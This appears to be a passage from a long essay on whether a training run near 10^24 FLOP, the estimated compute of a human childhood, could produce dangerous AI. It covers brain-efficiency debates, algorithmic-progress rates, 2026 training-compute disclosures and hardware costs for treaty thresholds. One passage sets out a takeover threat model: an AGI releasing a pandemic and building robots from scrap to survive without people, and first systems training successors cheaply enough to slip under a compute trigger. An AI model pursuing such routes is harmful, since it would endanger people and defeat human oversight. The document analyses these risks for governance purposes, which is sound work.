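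A genome therefore can't contain a trained brain the way a file contains a trained model. Nobody is born knowing Mandarin or calculus. The genome does have room for a plan for growing a brain, rules for how synapses change, drives such as hunger, and some ready-made skills, like a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth.

Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write before they train a model. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm that it edits. When developers train an AI to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the training procedure and the inner one is the player. For the brain, the outer algorithm was evolution, and the inner one is itself a learning algorithm. Engineers who write a learning algorithm by hand do what evolution did, and the training run that follows corresponds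 to a childhood.

Counting synapses makes this reply look stronger than it is, because a short program can lay out an enormous network if the network is repetitive, and an adult brain may hold much less information than its synapses could store. Byrnes first put the amount at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised his limit to 100 after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. A genome of 800 megabytes is 8% of the lower figure and 0.8% of the higher one. Most of what adults know must still come from learning, but the inherited part isn't negligible, and it includes the learning algorithm that the rest depends on.

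A small amount of information can also take a lot of computation to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, yet guessing it would take about 10^38 attempts on average. Cotra's genome anchor applies the same idea to minds by assuming a model with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, over 200 times fewer than GPT-3 has. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra's median estimate for finding the right numbers is still about 10^33 FLOP. That is about a billion times the computation a brain does during childhood. The estimate is so high because the model is assumed to do as much computation per second as a brain, and it may have to run for years before anyone can tell whether a change has helped.

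But a search has to succeed only once. After that, anyone who has the method can train a model without repeating the search, just as each baby grows up without repeating evolution. The evolution objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that a run of 10^24 FLOP could be enough, but it is a better reason to doubt that people will find the method soon. If the brain's learning algorithm depends on many details that people can find only by trial and error, and each trial takes as much compute as a brain uses in childhood, a billion trials would not be feasible. If it depends mostly on a few principles, researchers who understand them could skip nearly all of the trials.

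### Matching the brain and beating it

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought about how machines will compare with the brain. One expects machines to become far more efficient, because evolution has no foresight and put very little pressure on our ancestors to be good at programming or inventing technology, the skills that matter most in an AGI. The other expects machines to lag behind the brain for a long time. It holds that programmers would have to reproduce in code the finely tuned machinery that evolution built into the brain, perhaps something like a learning algorithm that has itself been through millions of lifetimes of training.

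Byrnes mostly rejects the second view. He accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuning, for example of the brain's architecture and the settings that control learning, but he thinks a small team of programmers could get these right with some trial and error. He isn't very sympathetic to the first view either. When people propose a better way to organise a mind, he usually finds that the brain already works that way or has a better design. He thinks moving from neurons to chips could matter more. For instance, the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and Byrnes considers all of it a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem chips don't have.

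The argument from the brain requires only that machines match the brain's efficiency, because a human-level run would then take about 10^24 FLOP, which is already below a trigger of 10^26. If machines became 1,000 times more efficient than people, the run would take only 10^21 FLOP. The trigger catches human-level runs only while machines are at least 100 times less efficient than the brain, so its defenders need the second school to be right. Byrnes is confident that a small team could do the fine-tuning, but that is a judgement about an algorithm nobody has written yet, so it can't rule that school out.

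Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds an extreme version of the first view. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he guessed that a superintelligence could run a mind equal to a human's on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human engineers eventually got an AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether getting close would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

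Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims. He finds plausible a critic's calculation that the 286 is too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of a live video. He adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge a person uses, and that it is too slow to work that knowledge out afresh instead. Most home computers of 1995 had no more than 16 megabytes of working memory, so the memory objection applies to Yudkowsky's milder claim too. Byrnes doesn't think the dispute affects any decision, because if a gaming PC can run an AGI, the technology will already be too widespread to control, whether or not a weaker machine could also run one.

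Yudkowsky gives more general reasons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as an imaginary dialogue. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so an act of perception can use no more than about 100 sequential steps. A chip can do a billion sequential steps a second. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible, so some tasks that take a chip little computation must take a brain a great deal. Precise hardware can likewise imitate noisy hardware more easily than the reverse. Yudkowsky adds that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes after each spike.

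Cannell disputes almost all of this. He argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the usual physical limit is for a very simple operation, switching one bit, whereas a synapse does something closer to a multiplication. An analogue device needs about 100,000 charge carriers to multiply reliably at 8-bit precision. The brain also spends energy moving signals along its wiring. Allowing for both, Cannell concludes that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the practical limit for its size. The need to limit energy use may also explain why the brain is slow, since a brain that ran a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts.

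*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) rejects Cannell's analysis of the brain's energy efficiency. Jess Riedel and David Wolpert, two scientists whom Carlsmith consulted, also doubted that the brain comes near the theoretical limits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020; Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). Neither was responding to Cannell, whose practical limit is much less demanding than Landauer's.

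Energy is the wrong quantity for the argument from the brain, because it limits how many operations a brain can perform, not how many a mind needs. A brain could use the least possible energy for each operation and still perform a million times more operations than necessary. Yudkowsky's point about ions has the same weakness, because a brain that wastes energy isn't necessarily wasting computation. His point about sequential steps is more relevant.

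Cannell has weaker evidence that the brain computes efficiently. People can recognise a complicated scene in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds, so the brain can't be taking many unnecessary steps. But each step may involve billions of neurons, so the total number of operations could still be large. Artificial networks trained on natural images also tend to develop the same kinds of feature detectors as the visual cortex, which Cannell takes as a sign that evolution and engineering have both found good solutions. They could also have converged on this design just because it is easy to find. Cannell admits that it is hard to say anything definite about this kind of efficiency. His analysis leaves out how efficient people's learned methods are, such as those for doing science, and he agrees that brains are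 probably very inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

Cannell gave a more direct comparison in reply to Byrnes's post. He estimated that the parts of the cortex that handle language use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. GPT-3's training run used 30 to 300 times as much. Cannell attributes the difference to a trade-off between model size and training data, in which the brain is like a very large model trained on little data and GPT-3 is a smaller model trained on a great deal. He thinks developers could spend roughly the same compute either on a brain-sized model that learns from one lifetime of experience or on a model 100 times smaller that learns for far longer.

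Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, has suggested that a brain as large as ours would ideally keep learning for millions of years, but that early humans would have died of other causes long before then. If so, the brain uses its computation inefficiently because it is too large for the amount of experience it gets, and a machine could reach the same ability with less than 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it explains much, partly because people's skills level off long before the end of their lives.

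Although Cannell rates the brain so highly, he does not expect machines to trail it for long. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he puts a 30-year human "training run" at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and predicts that AGI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He thinks the basic principles of intelligence are fairly easy to discover, since evolution found them several times and AI researchers had worked out much of them by the 1990s. If he is right, the minimum compute needed and the amount developers will use are both close to 10^24 FLOP. Training a human-level mind on a 1995 home computer would then probably be impossible, but human-level training runs would still fall below a trigger of 10^26 FLOP.

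### Forecasts drawn from biology

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mainly criticizes people who use numbers like these to predict when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky's first example is Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a brain does 10^13 operations per second, calculated that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for around the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed several years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec could graph only how much computing power people would have, while the date also depends on how much they know about building minds and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

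Yudkowsky compares the brain's computation to its power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, so the brain's total computation is just as useless for predicting when AGI will arrive.

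This is a convincing criticism of forecasts, but it weakens the upper limit much less. The brain does prove that a mind can run on 20 watts, even though that fact has never helped anyone predict when AGI will arrive. The computation figure also applies to machines better than the energy figure does. Carlsmith's estimate is already about what a computer would need, given the right software, whereas a chip can't copy the chemistry that lets neurons run on so little power. Still, the analogy is a useful warning. Engineers have known for decades that 20 watts is possible, yet Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that a 2021 GPU used about 30 times as much power as a brain for a similar rate of computation.

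For people who insist on using the biological totals, Yudkowsky suggests a better way to do it, which is to imagine a scale running from evolution's total to a single brain's. In 1960, someone with unlimited computing power might have found no quicker way to make an AGI than to rerun evolution, which he puts at about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the brain's total. He expects further discoveries to move it closer, because knowledge accumulates and developers profit from methods that need less compute. He calls this a clever argument for people who are already making a mistake, and prefers to ignore biology. But his reasoning supports the fourth step of the argument from the brain, that training keeps getting more efficient, without giving a date.

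Yudkowsky's main target was Cotra's forecast, which had a median of about 2050. In 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecast with events and concluded that its date was probably about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had predicted that the date was too late, but he had also expected some new approach to make her calculation irrelevant, and Alexander found that none had yet done so. Yudkowsky had also suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 would not be very much better. Developers have since built far more capable models than GPT-3, mostly by making them bigger and improving their methods step by step.

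The commenter David Schneider-Joseph found a different flaw, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so the penalty can't show how far AI has come. Similarly, 10^24 FLOP marks a point that developers could reach but doesn't show how near they are to it.

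### Which ability the figure covers

People can already do science, so the lifetime estimate covers at least that. But a dangerous AI may need much less than a whole human mind. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, Christiano recalled that chess once seemed to require all of a person's intelligence, but a brain far smaller than an insect's turned out to be enough to play much better than any human. Byrnes did a rough check and found this plausible, since a program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess player, probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, if designed purely for science and engineering, would far outperform humans at both.

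The chess comparison is limited because it concerns the size of the finished player, not the computation used to train it. A chess program can also play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately, whereas a scientist may wait months for the result of one experiment.

Byrnes thinks a model could reach human level on some of today's tests and still lack the ability that worries him most, which is figuring out how to do an unfamiliar task. The brain's example is especially relevant to that ability because a human lifetime includes learning to learn. Someone who needs only a fixed set of skills may find a way to get them with less compute.

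One human-level mind may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. The world already contains many brilliant people, some of them malicious, and none has destroyed it. Byrnes still thinks that one or a few AGIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably make and release a new deadly pandemic. Surviving without people would be harder, because an AGI would have to keep the power on and replace its own chips. Byrnes imagines one starting with a server, a solar cell and one remote-controlled robot, which builds a second robot from scrap, and so on. He concedes that this would not work if controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end GPUs. The danger then depends on how many copies of a trained mind its owners can run, which the lifetime estimate does not limit.

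The estimate doesn't cover minds far above human level either. Cannell expects superintelligence to need much more training compute than AGI. One of his readers replied that efficiency limits would hardly matter, because an AI could build a brain the size of a factory. That is a good answer to the claim that physics will keep machines near human level, but a factory-sized brain is also much easier for a government to find than a small one. If Cannell is right about superintelligence, a trigger of 10^26 FLOP might miss the first human-level systems and still catch the more powerful ones that follow, unless the first systems find a way to train their successors with less compute.

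## How fast AI training is approaching the figure

AI developers began using more than 10^24 FLOP in single training runs several years ago, and a run of that size is now small for the leading companies. No such run has yet produced a model that can do everything a competent adult can. So developers already have enough compute, but their training methods are less efficient than the brain's learning. How far they have to go depends on how much compute the most capable models need today and how fast that amount is falling.

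### Real training runs beside 10^24 FLOP

A simple formula gives the training compute of an ordinary language model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, on an earlier model that uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

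6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 = 3.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek then added reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and the training process adjusts its weights using feedback on its answers. This brought R1's total training compute to about 4×10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released later the same year, took about 5×10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the lifetime estimate |
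|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10^23 | about a third |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | about 4×10^24 | 4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | about 5×10^24 | 5 times |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10^26 | less than 100 times |
| Claude Mythos and OpenAI's "Spud" | 2026 | about 10^27 | 1,000 times |

The last row is an outsider's estimate, from a comment on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai*. The commenter assumed that a company could devote about 300 megawatts of its late-2025 capacity to one run, enough for about 200,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision, those chips have a peak rate of 4×10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, they would do about 1.3×10^27 operations in three months. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so totals for different precisions aren't strictly comparable.

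### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. Some were among the most capable in the industry, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times. Each model's total includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong post.

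McCandlish thinks that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that progress at the frontier tracks compute less closely than people expected. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their figures. Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that publishing it would have some downside for Anthropic.

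The disclosure gives an upper limit for most models but no exact figures. Anthropic did not publish which new algorithms it used or how much each one saved, so outsiders cannot calculate a yearly rate from the disclosure.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov thinks that Opus 5.5, from the tier below them, probably did too. The models below 10^26 FLOP would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

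Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the estimate of the hardware used from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Estimates of training compute inferred from chip counts and prices can evidently be too high by a factor of a few, and the figure of 10^27 for Mythos depends on the same kind of inference. For Fable 5.0, Nesov assumes 3×10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, which is 300 times the lifetime estimate.

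If the brain works at Carlsmith's central rate, training some of the best models of 2026 took up to 100 times as much computation as a person uses while growing up, and training the very best took perhaps 300 to 1,000 times as much. If the brain works at the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, and most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less.

### The gap in data is much larger than the gap in compute

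The argument from the brain is about compute efficiency, meaning how little computation a learner needs to reach a given ability. The common claim that machines learn far less efficiently than children is usually about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs, because machines need far more examples. A language model reads an enormous amount of text and does little computation on each word, whereas a person hears or reads perhaps 10^8 to 10^9 words while growing up and does a great deal of computation on each.

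| | A person by age thirty | The model underneath DeepSeek-R1 | The model compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10^8 to 10^9 | about 10^13 | 10,000 to 100,000 times more |
| Total FLOP | 10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | about 3 times more |
| FLOP per word | 10^15 to 10^16 | about 3×10^11 | 3,000 to 30,000 times fewer |

The table makes the model look too efficient in one respect, because it counts all of the brain's computation as language learning, including what the brain uses for walking and seeing. Cannell estimated that the parts of the cortex that handle language perform only 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over a lifetime. DeepSeek used roughly 300 to 3,000 times as much. But DeepSeek's model also does mathematics and writes programs, for which people use much more than their language areas, so this comparison probably makes the model look less efficient than it is. Even so, the gap in compute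 is smaller than the gap in data.

Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, which the data in the table don't include. Sight probably doesn't account for most of the difference, since people born blind grow up just as able to reason and talk.

A developer can match the brain's compute efficiency without matching its data efficiency. If trillions of words are available and each takes little compute to process, a model can reach a given ability with little total compute even if it learns much less from each word than a person does. Needing 10,000 times more text than a child therefore doesn't show that AI is far from a training run as compute-efficient as the brain.

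Sample efficiency still matters for skills that nobody has written trillions of words about, such as running laboratory experiments, where each result can take months. It has also improved in programs that learn video games and simulated physical tasks by trial and error. A study by Dorner, cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found that the amount of practice the best of these programs needed halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the level of performance.

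### Experiments with a child's supply of words

Alex Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to find out how well language models learn from as few words as a child hears. Teams may train on at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supply text that includes speech addressed to children, and test the models on grammar, language understanding and generalisation.

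The first year had more than 30 entries, and the winners beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, but mostly gained little. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries that used more training FLOP tended to score higher. The tests are narrow, though. A model that can identify which of two sentences is grammatical may be unable to write a program or plan an experiment, so the results don't show that 100 million words are enough for the abilities that matter here.

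In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how best to train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Making the model bigger and repeating the text helps only up to a point, after which the model starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Using 200 million tokens, they delayed this by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated by extrapolation that, with unlimited compute, the combined method would do as well as the standard one with about five times as much text. A single model eight times smaller than the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

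A fivefold saving is useful, but a model that needs 10,000 times more words than a person does would need five or six further savings of that size to catch up. Kim and colleagues also used more computation to achieve their saving, and the BabyLM results suggest a similar tradeoff. Improving sample efficiency this way makes a training run larger. The machine learns more like a brain, doing a great deal of work on each word, but its training compute gets no closer to the lifetime estimate.

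### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Leading AI models improve each year partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. Researchers call the efficiency gain algorithmic progress and express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability. If one developer reaches a certain score with 10^24 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 2.5×10^23, the rate is 4× a year. Developers rarely train the same model twice to measure this rate, so researchers estimate it from models that differ in both size and date.

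Ho and colleagues used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 that somebody had tested on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The error falls as either the model or the dataset grows. The researchers assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and looked for the factors that best fit the record. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted the error well for models they had left out of the fitting.

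By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, a reduction of nearly 3× a year. The uncertainty interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. Over the whole period, growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did.

This estimate is uncertain because newer models generally had both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. It also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out techniques that improve a model afterwards, such as getting it to reason step by step. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from those techniques.

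Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included that later progress by measuring what finished models can do. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability, using the models that had taken several tests to link the easy ones with the hard ones. They then related ability to training compute:

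ability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the amount by which ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

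e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. When k is small, compute adds little to ability, so the equation attributes most of the improvement to better methods. The estimate is 4× a year based on the Llama 2 models and 20× based on the Llama 3.1 models. The researchers are suspicious of the second number but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

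### Why estimates reach 60× a year

Peter Barnett puts the historical rate at 3× to 60× a year, drawing on the 2024 paper, a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher and a 2026 analysis by Anson Ho. The 60× figure is Scher's estimate of "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls once an earlier model has reached it.

Catch-up progress is arguably the right quantity for the argument from the brain, because a small project that wants a dangerous model doesn't have to invent the methods that first made one possible. It can arrive later and use whatever has become known in the meantime, including published models. It can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a process known as distillation, and the small model can then reach abilities it could not have reached with its own training compute alone. Ho and colleagues left distilled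 models out of the Rosetta Stone calculation because part of the computation behind them took place elsewhere, but distillation still reduces the compute a project needs if it can get hold of a suitable larger model.

Some of the difference probably isn't real. Developers tune newer models for well-known tests, and the questions can leak into the training data, so a small recent model may match an old large one on the tests but do worse at everything else. This would inflate any estimate that uses test scores, especially a catch-up estimate, which is made by finding small models with high scores.

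In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of 10× a year, which he takes to be the companies' own measurements. That is close to the Rosetta Stone figures. A rate between 3× and 10× seems the safest reading of the evidence, though governments can't rule out 60×.

### How long a hundredfold fall would take

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today. To bring that down to the lifetime estimate, methods have to become 100 times more efficient. At a steady rate of r per year, the time is

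years = log(100) / log(r)

The table also gives the time from 10^27 FLOP, the outside estimate for the largest models of 2026.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 | Years from 10^27 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A tenfold error in the starting point adds two years if training compute falls 3× a year, and half a year if it falls 60× a year. The estimate for the brain is also uncertain. If Byrnes's preferred inputs are right, a person's brain uses only 10^22 FLOP by adulthood. Matching it would then take a 10,000-fold fall from 10^26 FLOP, which doubles each time in the middle column.

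The count begins when somebody first trains a dangerous model. If a late-2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP is already dangerous, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall to 10^24 FLOP between early 2028 and early 2031. Barnett's definition of danger includes a system that can substantially help develop a harmful one. Claude already writes code, runs research experiments and handles part of the training work for its successors, as 自由時報 reported from Anthropic's earlier research, so the count has arguably begun. It may not have begun under Byrnes's standard, which requires an AI as capable as von Neumann in every respect.

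These dates are extrapolations. Developers could run out of improvements while training still takes far more compute than the lifetime estimate, or find the last tenfold reduction much harder than the first.

### Gains that shrink along with the run

Many improvements save more in large training runs than in small ones, but the table assumes they save the same in both. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, it might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

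Each improvement lowers the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so later improvements apply to smaller runs, where they can save less. Suppose two independent improvements each save 10× at 10^26 FLOP but only 3× at 10^25. The first cuts the compute needed from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The second then saves only 3×, leaving about 3×10^24. Multiplying the savings measured at 10^26 FLOP would have given a prediction of 10^24.

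Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of past progress was of this kind. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimates imply that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed a small modern model's improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together improved efficiency by only 7.9× over an older baseline design, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

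Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Since then, nearly all have used the transformer, which can process many tokens in parallel. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

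A second improvement also depends on scale. Developers used to make models too large for their training text, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion. The mistake matters little in small training runs but grows more important with scale. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for an overall gain of 3,360× at 2023 compute levels, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

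If they are right, the smooth yearly rate of algorithmic progress comes partly from growth in training compute. Training compute for notable models rose about 4.1× a year, so an invention from 2017 kept gaining value without anyone improving it. That weakens Matthew Barnett's suggestion that algorithms would keep improving during a pause until they matched the brain. If a pause froze the size of training runs, some of the measured progress would stop too, though researchers could still find new methods.

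But the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the researchers extrapolated their curves across many orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023 models. The two big changes also help well below 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3, trained with 3×10^23 FLOP, was already a transformer. A run at the lifetime estimate would therefore get most of the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues describe. It is less clear whether newer methods that developers found and tested in runs of 10^25 FLOP or more would work with less compute. DeepSeek-R1 shows that at least one of them, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, works at around 4×10^24 FLOP.

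Davidson thinks the distortion is small over a single year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. If it had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, they might have matched an old-method run of 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5×. The difference is modest because compute only tripled.

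Davidson asked whether progress would continue with compute held constant. The argument from the brain depends on the compute requirement falling a hundredfold, which would take it much further from the scale at which companies take their measurements. The correction should therefore be larger here than in Davidson's example, which makes the slower rows of the table more believable than the faster ones. Ho and colleagues say in the Rosetta Stone paper that they had too little data to test how much the rate depends on scale.

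### Signs of faster progress in 2026

The extrapolation could also be too slow. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Loss, the L of the scaling law, is the average error in predicting the next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

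Both more compute and better methods lower loss, so this acceleration does not directly measure algorithmic progress. Measures of overall ability did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample was small.

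Loss also doesn't capture anything that happens after pre-training. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite coming out almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. An estimate based on loss alone would have shown almost no algorithmic progress across these three models.

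According to 凤凰网, McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. There is still little public evidence for this. Nesov guesses that pre-training methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly 3, which would bring a model like Fable 5.0 down from 3×10^26 FLOP to 10^26. Ho and colleagues found the same yearly gain for 2012 to 2023, although Nesov's figure leaves out any gains from better reinforcement learning.

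## The hardware a run of 10^24 FLOP needs

A developer can do 10^24 FLOP quickly on many chips or slowly on a few. The time depends on the number of chips, their speed, and their utilisation, the share of the peak rate that they achieve in practice:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × utilisation)

An H100 has a peak rate of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend part of every run waiting for data. At 40%, a cluster of 1,000 H100s takes

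10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4) = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or 29 days

A single H100 would need about 80 years, so 80 of them need about a year.

### Time, price and power

The table gives the time for three sizes of run at the same 40%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and the purchase prices scale up from that figure. The power column allows 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

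| H100s | Price in 2025 | Power | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 24 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 80 | $2.5 million | 120 kW | 4 days | 1 year | 100 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.5 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 15 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 150 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

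The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states that this smallest cluster would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with five years in the table. MIRI's figure is lower because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit, and a utilisation of 50%. Together, these assumptions make each chip 2.5 times as fast as in the table. Scher and colleagues call them realistic but optimistic.

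MIRI's faster rate may be better for comparison with the brain, since Carlsmith thought 8-bit precision would probably be enough to represent a synapse. It also fits the draft treaty, which counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP. But the treaty measures a cluster's size as operations per second multiplied by bits per operation, so switching from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed of a run without increasing the cluster's measured size.

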